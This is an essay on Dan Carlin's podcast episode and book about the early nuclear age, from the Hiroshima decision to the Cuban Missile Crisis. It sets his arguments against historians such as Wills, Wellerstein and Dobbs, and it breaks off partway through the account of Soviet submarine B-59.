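# Dan Carlin on nuclear weapons as a precedent for existential technology

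## Dan Carlin's podcast episode and book on the nuclear age

The American podcaster Dan Carlin has told the story of the early nuclear age twice, in "The Destroyer of Worlds", a January 2017 episode of his show *Hardcore History*, and in parts of his 2019 book *The End Is Always Near*. Nuclear weapons were the first existential technology, meaning one that could end civilisation or humanity, so the years after 1945 are the earliest record of how governments behave when they have such a technology. Carlin's account of those years has reached a larger audience than most academic historians can expect.

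Carlin, born in 1965, took a history degree at the University of Colorado and worked as a television reporter and radio host. In Merion West's *What It Means to Be a Historian in the 21st Century*, he explains that he grew unhappy with radio in the late 1990s, after a change in the law let a few corporations buy up stations and programme hundreds of them remotely. He began podcasting in 2005 and started *Hardcore History* a year later. Garwood-Bish (2022), in *Democratizing History?*, a master's thesis on history podcasts, puts the show at well over a million downloads an episode and guesses that the true totals may reach tens of millions, but warns that nobody publishes complete figures and that not every download is listened to. The first episode lasted sixteen minutes, as Carlin assumed that his listeners already knew the history and wanted the kind of discussion history students have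 with each other. Listeners wrote in to ask for the background, and the episodes grew longer to include it.

The result is a long narration by one man, drawn from his reading of historians and broken up by "what if" questions that he mostly leaves open. "We don't really like giving answers on our podcasts," he told Merion West. "I ask questions." He calls himself a student or fan of history, not a historian. In Air Mail, a reviewer of *The End Is Always Near* (2019) thought some of his questions were too broad to pose meaningfully, let alone answer. That seems fair for the reviewer's two examples, whether hard times make people tougher and what widespread childhood trauma does to a society. It is less fair for the nuclear age, where the documents are plentiful and the decisions are few enough to follow one at a time.

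### The episode

Carlin released "The Destroyer of Worlds" on 24 January 2017 (some directories list it under the 25th). The episode runs just under six hours. It carries the label "Blitz", which Carlin had previously used for shorter shows, each on a single speculative theme, the longest of which ran two hours and forty minutes. He tells listeners, "Strap in, get ready for a six-hour blitz edition," according to the machine transcript behind Podcast Mentions' *Show 59 Blitz The Destroyer Of Worlds*.

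The episode is long because Carlin had planned a show about the Cuban Missile Crisis, the October 1962 confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but gave extensive background first. According to Dahan (2017), who reviewed the episode for a student newspaper, the crisis does not come up until four and a half hours in. "I am addicted to context," Carlin admits. The background starts with eyewitness accounts of the American atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and continues through the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Carlin consulted about forty books. For the first time, he also split a show into three parts and included archive recordings. In one of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, recalls the line of Hindu scripture that gives the episode its title.

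Carlin openly borrows from historians. He quotes Garry Wills, who wrote *Bomb Power*, about twenty-four minutes into the episode and Susan Southard's book on Nagasaki a few minutes later. He then quotes David Holloway on Stalin, Evan Thomas on Eisenhower and Michael Dobbs on the Cuban missile crisis. Most of the facts in the episode therefore come from other people, and a listener can trace many of them. Carlin chooses the material and poses the question that connects it.

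In *Show 59*, Carlin (2017) asks, "What happens if human beings can't handle the power of their own weaponry?" Dahan lists several smaller questions that follow from it. Could people stop developing more powerful weapons if they wanted to? Can one man bear the burden of being able to end the world? Has humanity avoided nuclear war because its ethics have improved, and if so, will the improvement last?

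By the opening of part three, Carlin is treating the subject as a debate over whether people can "evolve" to deal with their weapons technology. He uses the British philosopher Bertrand Russell to represent the pessimistic side. People on Russell's side, he says, would object that "the game itself is too dangerous because it involves brinkmanship", that is, pressing a dispute close to war so that the other side gives way first. Russell compared the situation to walking a tightrope, which one may expect a man to manage for some minutes but not for two hundred years. The episode's story offers little comfort on this point because it covers only seventeen years. Russell could grant that every leader up to 1962 kept his balance and still doubt that leaders would keep it for the next hundred and eighty-three.

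### The weapons and deterrence

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, in which heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium split and release neutrons that split others. Both of the bombs dropped on Japan worked this way. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to force forms of hydrogen, which have light nuclei, to fuse, and it can release far more energy. The yield of either bomb is the weight of TNT that would explode with the same force. The first full test of the hydrogen design, which the Americans called Ivy Mike, yielded 10.4 megatons, or 10.4 million tons of TNT, in 1952. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An interview with Annie Jacobsen* gives this as about a thousand Hiroshimas, but on the usual estimate of fifteen kilotons for Hiroshima, the ratio is nearer seven hundred.

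The American monopoly was short. The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949 and China by 1964, according to PBS Wisconsin's introduction to a lecture on the period. Once two hostile states both have the weapon, each can try to deter the other from attacking by making it expect unacceptable retaliation. Deterrence works only if enough of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, and the attacker believes the defender would use them. The attacker must also weigh the consequences of attacking, with roughly correct information about the situation.

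The last condition has worried people who knew the weapons well. Richard Garwin, who designed the Ivy Mike device in his early twenties, told Jacobsen, a journalist who wrote a book-length scenario of a nuclear war, that his greatest fear had always been the madman, a leader who launches for no reason anyone else can follow. Threatening such a person with retaliation may achieve nothing. Threats also do little against an accident or a false alarm, because in those cases nobody has decided to attack.

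### The book and the Long Peace

*The End Is Always Near* came out in October 2019 and became a New York Times bestseller. The Associated Press (2019) called it "a book about nasty things": epidemics, famine, sieges, the collapse of civilisations and nuclear war. Much of it reworks the podcast. The chapters on toughness and childhood return to the questions of two shows from 2009 and 2010, and a passage from Wills about President Truman appears in both the nuclear episode and the book. The subtitle runs from the Bronze Age collapse to nuclear near misses, and Carlin wants readers to see the nuclear material, at the modern end of that range, as one more case of something that keeps happening to people.

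Carlin stresses the continuity between ancient and nuclear destruction. In a passage collected on Goodreads' *The End is Always Near Quotes*, he cites the historian Gwynne Dyer's remark that the Assyrian king Sennacherib destroyed Babylon as thoroughly as a nuclear bomb would have. The only difference, Carlin adds, is that the ancient world needed far more human muscle. That difference matters more than he suggests, because the need for labour limited what Sennacherib could destroy. His army could level one city in a season and then had to march to the next, which gave its victims' allies time to respond. With nuclear weapons, a government can destroy all of its enemy's large cities in an afternoon.

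Carlin's main question about war in the book is "Have we seen the last of the big wars?" He starts from what some writers call the Long Peace, the period since 1945 without a direct all-out war between great powers. He contrasts it with the world wars, the Napoleonic Wars, the Thirty Years' War, the Hundred Years' War and the Punic Wars, and observes that such wars stopped at about the time weapons became far more powerful.

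Either great powers will fight each other again, this time with nuclear weapons, or they have stopped for the first time in history. Carlin finds both hard to believe. A third world war sounds like fantasy to people who have never lived through a world war, but a permanent end to such wars would break a pattern as old as written records. Carlin remarks that "it's never wise to bet against any of the four horsemen long term", referring to war, famine, plague and death.

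He treats pandemics in the same way. He writes that a great plague in the twenty-first century is both a fantasy and "extremely possible". A few months after publication, he discussed the coronavirus in History on the Net's *Why Dan Carlin Believes That The End is Always Near*. Covid-19 was much less severe than the Black Death, and Carlin said in that interview that it was nowhere near as bad as an Ebola outbreak would be. Still, it is a decent example of his point that how unreal a disaster seems is poor evidence of whether it will happen.

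The Long Peace has lasted just over eighty years, but a long peace has given people false confidence before. Europe went ninety-nine years without a general war between 1815 and the outbreak of the First World War in 1914, although Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea in the middle of that period and Prussia crushed France in 1870–71.

The Long Peace also depends partly on how war is defined. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but Carlin writes that all the great powers needed a plausible way to deny that this was the Third World War. When a reporter suggested the phrase "police action", Truman adopted it. Carlin explains that nuclear weapons could be used in a war, but not in a police action. On this account, the Long Peace held in Korea partly because leaders on several sides chose to describe the fighting in a way that let them keep it limited,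 which is hard to read as a sign that great powers had lost the habit of war.

Deterrence is the obvious explanation given the timing, but the timing also fits others, such as the memory of two world wars or the change in ethics that Carlin raises in the episode. Carlin notes that by the last year of the First World War, every nation that had started it was exhausted, and the damage had reached countries that had taken no part. Everyone knew this in 1939, so the destructiveness of great-power war was not enough on its own to end it. Nuclear weapons may have changed this by letting leaders foresee the ruin before the first shot and know that it would reach them within hours. This favours deterrence over memory alone, though far from conclusively.

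### How bombing cities came to look reasonable

Carlin draws on the bombing of cities in the Second World War to explain how a nuclear war could happen even if nobody wants one. He had covered the bombing in a 2012 episode, "Logical Insanity", and he uses the phrase again in the book. It refers to his argument that each step towards killing civilians in large numbers looked logical to the people who took it, but the steps taken together were insane.

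American planners had designed an air force for precision because the prewar public would not have accepted the targeting of women and children. By 1944, Carlin writes, the same people had largely shed those concerns. In the Goodreads collection, he says, "In war, rational decisions are made for less than rational situations." Bombers that flew by day without escort suffered terrible losses, while those that flew by night could seldom hit a factory but could usually find a city. Once commanders accepted that a city was the smallest target they could reliably hit, the workers' houses became part of the target, and fire did more damage to houses than explosives did. At every point the alternative was to give up the only available means of attack in a war that nobody thought they could risk losing.

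A story from outside Carlin's book shows the state of mind at the end of the process. In the opening of Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (excerpted by Barnes & Noble), the commander of the US Army Air Forces, Henry Arnold, asks General Curtis LeMay in the spring of 1945 when the war will end. LeMay's bombers were then burning Japan's cities, and his staff treated the question as a scheduling problem. They counted the cities they had not yet hit, worked out how many bombs these would need and how long the crews would take to deliver them, and arrived at the first of September. One raid on Tokyo that March had already killed perhaps 100,000 people, comparable to the toll at Hiroshima. For men who thought in these terms, the atomic bomb needed no new moral decision, because it let one aircraft do what had taken several hundred.

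One objection is that calling a step "reasonable to those who took it" can slide into calling it "reasonable", and some people at the time saw where the steps led. George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, attacked the bombing of German cities in the House of Lords in February 1944. Carlin himself reports that Churchill worried about the loss of a European heritage going back to Roman times. The objection does limited harm to the argument and may even sharpen it, because Churchill had doubts and the authority to act on them, yet the bombing went on.

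Carlin applies the same pattern to nuclear war. If a global thermonuclear war brings on a new dark age, he writes, "it won't be because that's what anybody wanted at the time". This is the weak point of deterrence, which relies on leaders' desire to avoid a catastrophe to keep them from causing one. Most of the men who later burned German and Japanese cities would have been appalled at the idea in 1939. Carlin places Truman's use of the atomic bomb in the same sequence and doubts that the president had as many options as people now like to think.

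## The first leaders and scientists to decide about the bomb

### Changing humanity or managing the weapons

The debate that runs through Carlin's episode began within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. On 18 August 1945 the magazine editor Norman Cousins published an essay, which Arms Control Wonk's *Modern Man is Obsolete* (2017) quotes at length. He argued that people had leapt centuries ahead in inventing a new world but knew almost nothing about their part in it. He thought they might catch up if they had time, but that the bomb had taken that time away. Cousins wanted a "world conscience" and, eventually, a world government.

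Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell held similar views. Carlin uses Einstein to represent the belief that people would destroy themselves unless they reached a higher standard of conduct. In 1955 both men signed a manifesto that called on world leaders to settle their conflicts peacefully. The Marginalian (2019) recounts that Einstein signed it days before his death.

Carlin contrasts them with the strategists at RAND, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. These strategists assumed that states would remain rivals and asked how they could own the bomb without using it. In a typical RAND study from the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground at its overseas bases. He recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the foreign bases only for refuelling,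 which would make war less likely without requiring anyone to become more ethical.

Each side had a good objection to the other. World government was generations away, if it could come at all, and the weapons already existed. Deterrence could begin at once, but Russell's tightrope objection applied to it. Governments followed RAND's approach. In *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, the arms-control historian Michael Krepon describes the result as learning to live with the bomb "without domesticating it".

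### What Truman decided about Hiroshima

Harry Truman had been president for less than four months when an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Carlin argues that Truman had little choice about using the bomb, an argument he takes from Garry Wills. In the passage that Goodreads reproduces, Wills predicts that if Truman had held the bomb back and the public had found out, the families of every American killed after it was ready would have been furious. There would have been calls to impeach Truman and to court-martial General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The two men would have spent billions of dollars, and drawn talent away from the rest of the war, for nothing.

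Wills persuasively explains why nobody in Washington was likely to shelve the bomb, but his account leaves a good deal unexplained. Bereaved families might have demanded that Truman use the weapon, but they would hardly have insisted on a particular city or on a second bomb three days after the first. Wills also assumes that Truman knew what he was choosing between.

The usual picture of Truman carefully weighing the bomb against an invasion comes largely from a 1947 *Harper's* article by Henry Stimson, his Secretary of War. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) points out that Stimson was one of the decision-makers and was justifying what they had done.

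The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman did not make the decision to use the bomb. The project was already going ahead without presidential direction when he inherited it, and Groves described the president's role as "one of noninterference". Truman did make one choice before the attack, when he backed Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto, the old imperial capital and the first city on the target list. According to Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, the president mistakenly thought he was choosing between a city and a military base. He probably learned that Hiroshima was a city only on 8 August. By then the Nagasaki mission was under way, and he did not know that a second bomb was ready. The day after Nagasaki he ordered the atomic bombing to stop and told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing "all those kids". Wellerstein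 considers this order Truman's first properly informed decision about the bomb.

Much of the case rests on Truman's journal from the Potsdam conference in July. After talking to Stimson about Kyoto, he wrote that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". Historians had long known the entry. In the interview *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (Thomas, 2026), Wellerstein says he came to think it more sensible to assume Truman believed what he wrote. Wellerstein has also seen no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final strike order, which Stimson and General George Marshall approved. Most historians assume somebody must have shown it to him.

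Documents may be missing because people talk without taking notes, and Wellerstein accepts that the record has gaps. There is also evidence against the argument. Stimson had warned Truman in June that the bombing of Japan might give the United States a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", so the president knew roughly what American bombers did to cities. He also had some idea of the atomic bomb's power. Kuznick quotes Truman's diary for 25 July, in which he wondered whether the bomb was the "fire destruction" of biblical prophecy.

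The dates raise a further difficulty. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) reports Wellerstein's view that Truman was sincere when he publicly called Hiroshima "a military base". But Truman used those words in a radio address on the evening of 9 August, a day after he had supposedly learned the truth. Perhaps he read out a speech his staff had drafted earlier. Wellerstein also told Thomas that people often half-know a thing before they fully know it. That is plausible for a man receiving such reports, but it makes the claim harder to test. The part about Nagasaki is better supported, because the July order let the Air Force drop further bombs as they became ready, without asking the president again.

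Carlin (2025) talked with Wellerstein for 83 minutes in *EP-34 Atomic Accountability*, an episode of his interview show *Hardcore History: Addendum*. In his endorsement of Wellerstein's book, he calls it "historical research at its best" and writes that "if Alex Wellerstein is right", nobody will be able to discuss the bombings again without taking its points into account. Carlin is plainly impressed, but the endorsement does not amount to a change of mind, and he does not withdraw the argument he took from Wills.

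Wills and Wellerstein both deny that Truman freely weighed his options, but they disagree about why. On Wills's account, any president would have used the bomb, however well informed, while on Wellerstein's, a single frank briefing in July might have saved Nagasaki and possibly Hiroshima.

### Oppenheimer's visit and the custody of the bomb

In October 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer went to see Truman and spoke of having blood on his hands. Carlin gives two versions of the story, both in Podcast Mentions. In Michio Kaku and Daniel Axelrod's *To Win a Nuclear War*, Oppenheimer says it to the president. In the other, from Jean-Jacques Salomon, he wrings his hands and says it to the diplomat Dean Acheson. Truman later tells Acheson in coarse language never to bring Oppenheimer back, since Truman was the one who had dropped the bomb.

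Wellerstein thinks Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman went badly for reasons Oppenheimer probably misread, though people usually tell the story to show a callous president and a scientist with a conscience. Truman always insisted in public that he felt no remorse, but in private he called the bomb a weapon that murders civilians "by the wholesale". If he had barely taken part in the decision and had then discovered what it meant, hearing Oppenheimer claim the guilt for himself would have been painful.

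Truman's discomfort affected who controlled the bomb. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, military leaders pressed him to give them custody of the atomic bombs, which a civilian agency held. He refused. Wellerstein quotes him as telling them, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." From then on, only the president could order the bombs' use. Truman wanted that rule to restrain the generals, but it also left the decision to one person, which Carlin finds hard to reconcile with democratic government.

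Carlin also presents a more aggressive Truman. Kaku and Axelrod, whom he quotes on the Berlin crisis, write that the president had by then threatened the Soviets with atomic attack four times. What counts as a threat is debatable. During the blockade, Truman sent Britain B-29s of the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. In the summer of 1948, he bluffed with the weapon in public while privately withholding it from his own officers.

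### The case for preventive war

In a preventive war, a country attacks a rival because it expects the rival to be more dangerous later. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and some people thought it should fight the Soviet Union, or at least threaten to, during that time. They reasoned that the Soviets would soon build their own bomb, that a war after that could ruin both countries, and that even a small yearly risk of one adds up. At one per cent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without a war is about 45 per cent.

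Carlin approaches this argument through William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a book about the mathematician John von Neumann that also discusses Russell. The two men wanted different things, though they are often grouped together as advocates of preventive war. Russell, like Einstein, wanted a single authority over atomic weapons. Between 1945 and 1948 he urged the West to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of them and to threaten war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way. In the early 1950s Russell denied ever having supported a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had and said he did not repent.

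Von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised RAND, seems not to have wanted a bargain. The best-known evidence is a remark that *Life* magazine printed after his death in 1957: if people were for bombing the Russians tomorrow, why not today, and if today at five o'clock, why not at one? A second-hand quip is weak evidence of a considered policy, though it is consistent with the militant anti-communism he professed to a Senate committee in 1955.

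One listener finished the episode in 2017 convinced that Truman had been a horrible president. In an online discussion, he argued that Truman had two sane options: keep the monopoly by threatening war on anyone who built a bomb, or make an all-out push for peace. In his view, Truman instead bullied the Soviets for short-term gains and did nothing to slow their programme. He said he would have looked for the Soviet weapons sites from the air and bombed them with conventional explosives.

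Another participant raised practical objections. The sites might be in Kazakhstan, beyond the reach of propeller-driven bombers without bases nearby. Soviet factories had built about 40,000 aircraft in 1944 alone. Stalin could respond by occupying Western Europe and daring the Americans to drop atomic bombs on Paris. When the listener proposed bases in Finland, Germany, China and Japan, his critic pointed out that the Red Army might reach some of those places first and that China was in a civil war. Long-range jet bombers would arrive only in the 1950s, too late to help.

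The critic had the stronger argument, although he overlooked the B-36, a very long-range bomber that entered service in 1948. The United States was short of bombs as well as bases. Wellerstein notes that Truman learned surprisingly late how small the American stockpile was in 1947, and official figures released since put it at thirteen weapons. No one knew how long the American monopoly would last, either. American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first in August 1949. Government planners considered preventive war in 1950 and rejected it, partly on moral grounds and partly because they expected the Soviet army to survive an atomic attack and overrun most of Europe and Asia.

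The United States had at least tried the peaceful course in 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman sent to the United Nations, proposed an international authority over all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused. Ross lists the choice of Baruch among Truman's missteps, but a softer envoy would still have had to persuade Stalin to let foreign inspectors into his laboratories.

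Someone else in the online discussion objected that people can ask such questions only because history went as it did. The listener thought this bias supported his argument, because anyone who ignored it would take survival as proof that Truman had chosen well. He is right that survival is weak evidence. He also bet that in most of the ways history could have gone after 1953, millions of Americans died in a nuclear war. Nobody can check that estimate, but the case for preventive war depends on one like it, because a strike would certainly start a war to prevent one that might never happen.

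### From the Soviet bomb to the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, weeks after Truman announced the Soviet test, several senior admirals told Congress that bombing Soviet cities would be futile and immoral. Carlin takes the scene from Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*. The admirals had their own interests in the matter. The Secretary of Defense had cancelled their new aircraft carrier that spring while the Air Force was buying B-36s, and the Navy wanted an atomic role for its own planes. Even so, their objection was close to what Truman had privately told the military the year before, but the plans to bomb cities stayed in place.

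That same month a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the government against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Carlin reports their practical argument that atomic bombs could already destroy cities and so were deterrent enough. They also objected on moral grounds, because a bomb with no upper limit to its power suited no target smaller than a large city, and most of the committee thought it might become a weapon of genocide. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Instruments could detect a test from far away, so the pledge would need no inspectors.

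Fermi and Rabi had recognized a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all hold back but each has reason not to. Their idea might well have failed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But this doesn't refute the committee's practical argument, because the United States could have answered a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large and growing stock of atomic bombs. Waiting to see whether the Soviets tested first would have been somewhat risky, but probably less so than people feared in 1949.

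By Wellerstein's account, Truman was noncommittal and even sceptical until the secret debate leaked in November, when a senator mentioned the new bomb on television. If Truman refused to build it, he would have to tell voters, after the Soviet test and during a panic about communists, that he had declined a stronger weapon. He came to think the bomb was inevitable and gave the order on 31 January 1950. Wills's argument about public fury over an unused weapon fits this decision better than it fits Hiroshima, because the public knew about the choice beforehand and Truman felt the pressure.

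### NSC-68 and Korea

On the day he announced the hydrogen bomb, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy. This led to NSC-68, a seventy-page secret paper that a committee under the official Paul Nitze finished in April 1950. In his book, Carlin stresses the paper's apocalyptic tone, which reflected the committee's belief that civilisation itself was at stake. The committee wanted to continue work on the hydrogen bomb and hugely increase spending on conventional forces. In the excerpt in Dickinson College's *NSC-68 (1950)*, it allowed any measures against Soviet designs, "covert or overt, violent or non-violent", so long as they were not excessive or misdirected.

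Truman did not adopt the paper when it reached him. He signed it only after North Korea invaded the South in June and he sent troops. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of Nitze, credits that decision with tripling the next year's defence budget. Nitze's committee had supplied the programme, but the money came only after a war the committee had not predicted.

The same government fought very cautiously in Korea. It called the war a "police action" partly to keep it small, and the other powers also tried to limit it. Soviet pilots, for example, fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew but kept quiet, because admitting it would have brought demands to retaliate against the Soviet Union.

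The restraint was still shaky. In November 1950 a careless answer by Truman at a press conference left the impression that he might use atomic weapons in Korea. The following spring he decided to dismiss his commander there, the popular General Douglas MacArthur, and needed the support of the military chiefs. Wellerstein argues that he won it by giving the armed forces several atomic cores, the parts that make a bomb nuclear. Truman had defended civilian custody of the weapons for five years, but he gave up some of it to assert civilian control over a general. He kept the sole right to order an attack.

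These bargains fit the pattern Carlin saw in the bombing of cities, but this time the people making them had no precedent to guide them. Most of the choices are defensible individually, but they were avoidable, since Oppenheimer's committee and even some self-interested admirals had warned of the danger in advance. Truman's own views did not help much either. Wellerstein thinks he was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century, but the US arsenal grew from two atomic bombs at the end of 1945 to more than eight hundred by the time he left office in January 1953.

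## Restraint and luck up to the Cuban Missile Crisis

### Eisenhower's bluff and Kennedy's options

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the US nuclear arsenal was growing fast, and he didn't want to pay for an army as large as the Soviet one. Under his declared policy of massive retaliation, he threatened a large nuclear response to aggression without specifying how much aggression would trigger it. As Sahay (2020) summarizes the reasoning in *The Dilemmas of Deterrence*, Eisenhower could prevent a nuclear war only by convincing everyone that he wasn't afraid to fight one.

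Carlin treats Eisenhower's nuclear policy as a bluff. He relies on Evan Thomas's *Ike's Bluff*, which connects the president's near addiction to card games with how he dealt with other governments. Thomas argues that Eisenhower never told anyone whether he would have used the weapons. Carlin also cites the RAND strategist Herman Kahn's idea of a red button that isn't connected to anything, which would deter as well as a real one as long as the other side never found out.

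A bluff of this kind is easy to make, but it works only while nobody calls it. The Soviets were most likely to call it in West Berlin, which the Western powers held deep inside communist East Germany. If Soviet troops had taken the city, Eisenhower would have had to start a nuclear war or admit that he had never meant to. The threat also became harder to believe as Soviet bombers and missiles gained the range to hit American cities.

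Nikita Khrushchev, who became Soviet leader after Stalin's death, was in Carlin's words "every bit as good of a bluffer as Eisenhower was". He boasted in the late 1950s that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach the United States. American satellite photographs showed how few he had in 1961, and that October a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the American force was far stronger. Khrushchev did have shorter-range missiles, and the following year he secretly shipped some to Cuba.

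By then John F. Kennedy had replaced massive retaliation with flexible response, a declared policy of having military options short of all-out nuclear war. Carlin calls this one of the biggest changes in nuclear history but then qualifies the claim. According to Podcast Mentions, he says he was better at explaining the policy before he read newer books by historians such as Francis Gavin, who think it was "much more for PR than what it really was on the ground".

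Kennedy's words in October 1962 support Gavin. He announced on television that any missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere would bring a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union, which was still Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation. *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Sherwin, 2020) quotes him telling his military chiefs a few days earlier that if the Soviets answered an attack on Cuba by seizing Berlin, he would have "only one alternative, which is to fire nuclear weapons". Nearly two years into his presidency, he still had no flexible option in Berlin, where he most needed one.

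### The thirteen days as Carlin tells them

Soviet diplomats had assured Kennedy that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba, and in September he had publicly warned of grave consequences if any did. On 16 October his national security adviser told him that a U-2 spy plane had photographed missile sites under construction there. In Carlin's telling, more missiles came closer to readiness each day, so the longer Kennedy deliberated, the more dangerous an attack on the sites became.

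Kennedy's September warning had already narrowed his choices. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers on the first day of the crisis, in a recording that Bernstein quotes in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would now increase the risks.

The military chiefs wanted air strikes followed by an invasion. Carlin gives two reasons why Kennedy was slow to accept their advice. In April 1961 he had approved a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, which failed badly, and he regretted not having asked the experts harder questions. He had also been handing out copies of *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's book about how European governments got into the First World War.

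Kennedy chose a naval blockade but called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war, much as Truman had called the Korean War a police action. The blockade could stop more missiles from arriving but did nothing about those already in Cuba. General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan's cities in 1945 and now ran the Air Force, told the president that this was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

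After Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, American nuclear forces went to a higher alert than ever before, and people stocked up on food. Officials planned to evacuate the country's leaders, but Jacqueline Kennedy said she would rather stay in Washington and die with her family. Carlin is most moved by a reply from Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, who said "I hope so" when an aide dropped him off one night and told him he would see him in the morning.

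Khrushchev at first wrote that the blockade was "outright banditry". But two days later, in a private letter that Sherwin quotes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, he compared himself and Kennedy to men pulling on a rope with "the knot of war" in it. If they pulled too hard, neither could untie it and someone would have to cut it. He offered to remove the Soviet missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. On 27 October he publicly asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey as well. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer, while his brother Robert privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would go too. Khrushchev agreed the next morning over Moscow radio, because a coded message would have taken too long.

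Carlin notes that Kennedy worried about looking weak if he took a deal. Kennedy kept secret his agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey, and for years most Americans believed he had simply stood firm until the Soviets gave way.

### How much of the credit belongs to Kennedy

In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Carlin called the Cuban Missile Crisis a hopeful moment. He thought the odds had overwhelmingly favoured nuclear war. He said he had never been a Kennedy worshipper, but that Kennedy "by himself" probably made decisions that saved a hundred million lives or more, because everyone around him wanted a course that would have led to those deaths. Carlin thought this was possible because one man could decide without having to win over a crowd.

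"Everyone around him" is too strong. Kennedy himself was ready to bomb and invade on the first day. Sherwin credits Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, with helping to change his mind. Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Kennedy also had time to reconsider, because he kept the crisis secret for nearly a week by pressing newspapers to hold their stories, so he could think without public pressure to act.

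Carlin's judgement fits the last weekend of the crisis better. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The military chiefs all urged Kennedy to bomb the launch site, but he refused. Most of his civilian advisers opposed trading away the missiles in Turkey, but he kept returning to the idea. The historian Sheldon Stern, who listened to hundreds of hours of Kennedy's recordings, describes a secret fallback plan in History News Network's *"The Silent Guns of Two Octobers" Reviewing a New History* (2020). The United Nations would propose the trade as its own idea, and Kennedy would accept it openly, although he expected it to hurt him in the November elections.

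There is also good reason to think an invasion would have turned nuclear. The Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, which Washington learned only in 1992. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, later said that the Soviets would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against the invaders and that the United States would have had to respond with its own. For a hundred million people to die, the war would still have had to spread from Cuba to American and Soviet cities, which is likely enough to worry about but impossible to check. Kennedy made a similar guess when he told his press secretary that a mistake by him could kill 200 million people.

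The bigger problem with "by himself" is that it leaves out Khrushchev. On 24 October Rusk said that the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had just blinked, and many histories repeated his picture of Soviet ships turning back in front of American destroyers. Dobbs (2008), in *One Minute To Midnight*, plotted the ships' positions and found that no such confrontation took place. Khrushchev's orders to turn back had gone out at about 3 a.m. Washington time on 23 October, roughly thirty-one hours before Rusk's remark. When Rusk spoke, the ships carrying missiles were at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship.

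Carlin knows this, and in the episode he quotes Dobbs as saying that Khrushchev did blink, but thirty hours before Washington noticed. Oddly, he told Fridman little of this.

Khrushchev's caution had limits. He let five ships already close to Cuba continue, one of them carrying nuclear warheads, and he left four submarines near the blockade line. He had also caused the crisis by sending the missiles. Sherwin thinks he learned this kind of deterrence from the Americans, who had a policy of massive retaliation and missiles in Turkey, about 130 miles from Soviet territory. Eisenhower had agreed to put those missiles there, and they became operational under Kennedy. The historian Serhii Plokhy, whom Arms Control Wonk quotes in *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that both leaders "marched from one mistake to another". Kennedy's restraint probably saved an enormous number of lives,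 as did Khrushchev's, but both men had helped to create the danger.

### Submarine B-59 and the argument about luck

Neither leader could control everyone who carried his weapons. Dobbs told New Hampshire Public Radio (2008) that the real danger came less from either leader than from the chance events that follow once armed forces start to move. Several such events happened on 27 October. Soviet officers shot down the U-2 over Cuba without authorisation from Moscow. The northern lights blinded another U-2 pilot on a flight towards the North Pole, and he strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the American fighters that escorted him home carried nuclear missiles.

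The best-known incident involved one of the four submarines, B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what these signals meant, but Moscow had not passed this on to its submarines. B-59 had no air conditioning, and even its coolest compartment had reached 45°C. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow and did not know whether a war had begun.

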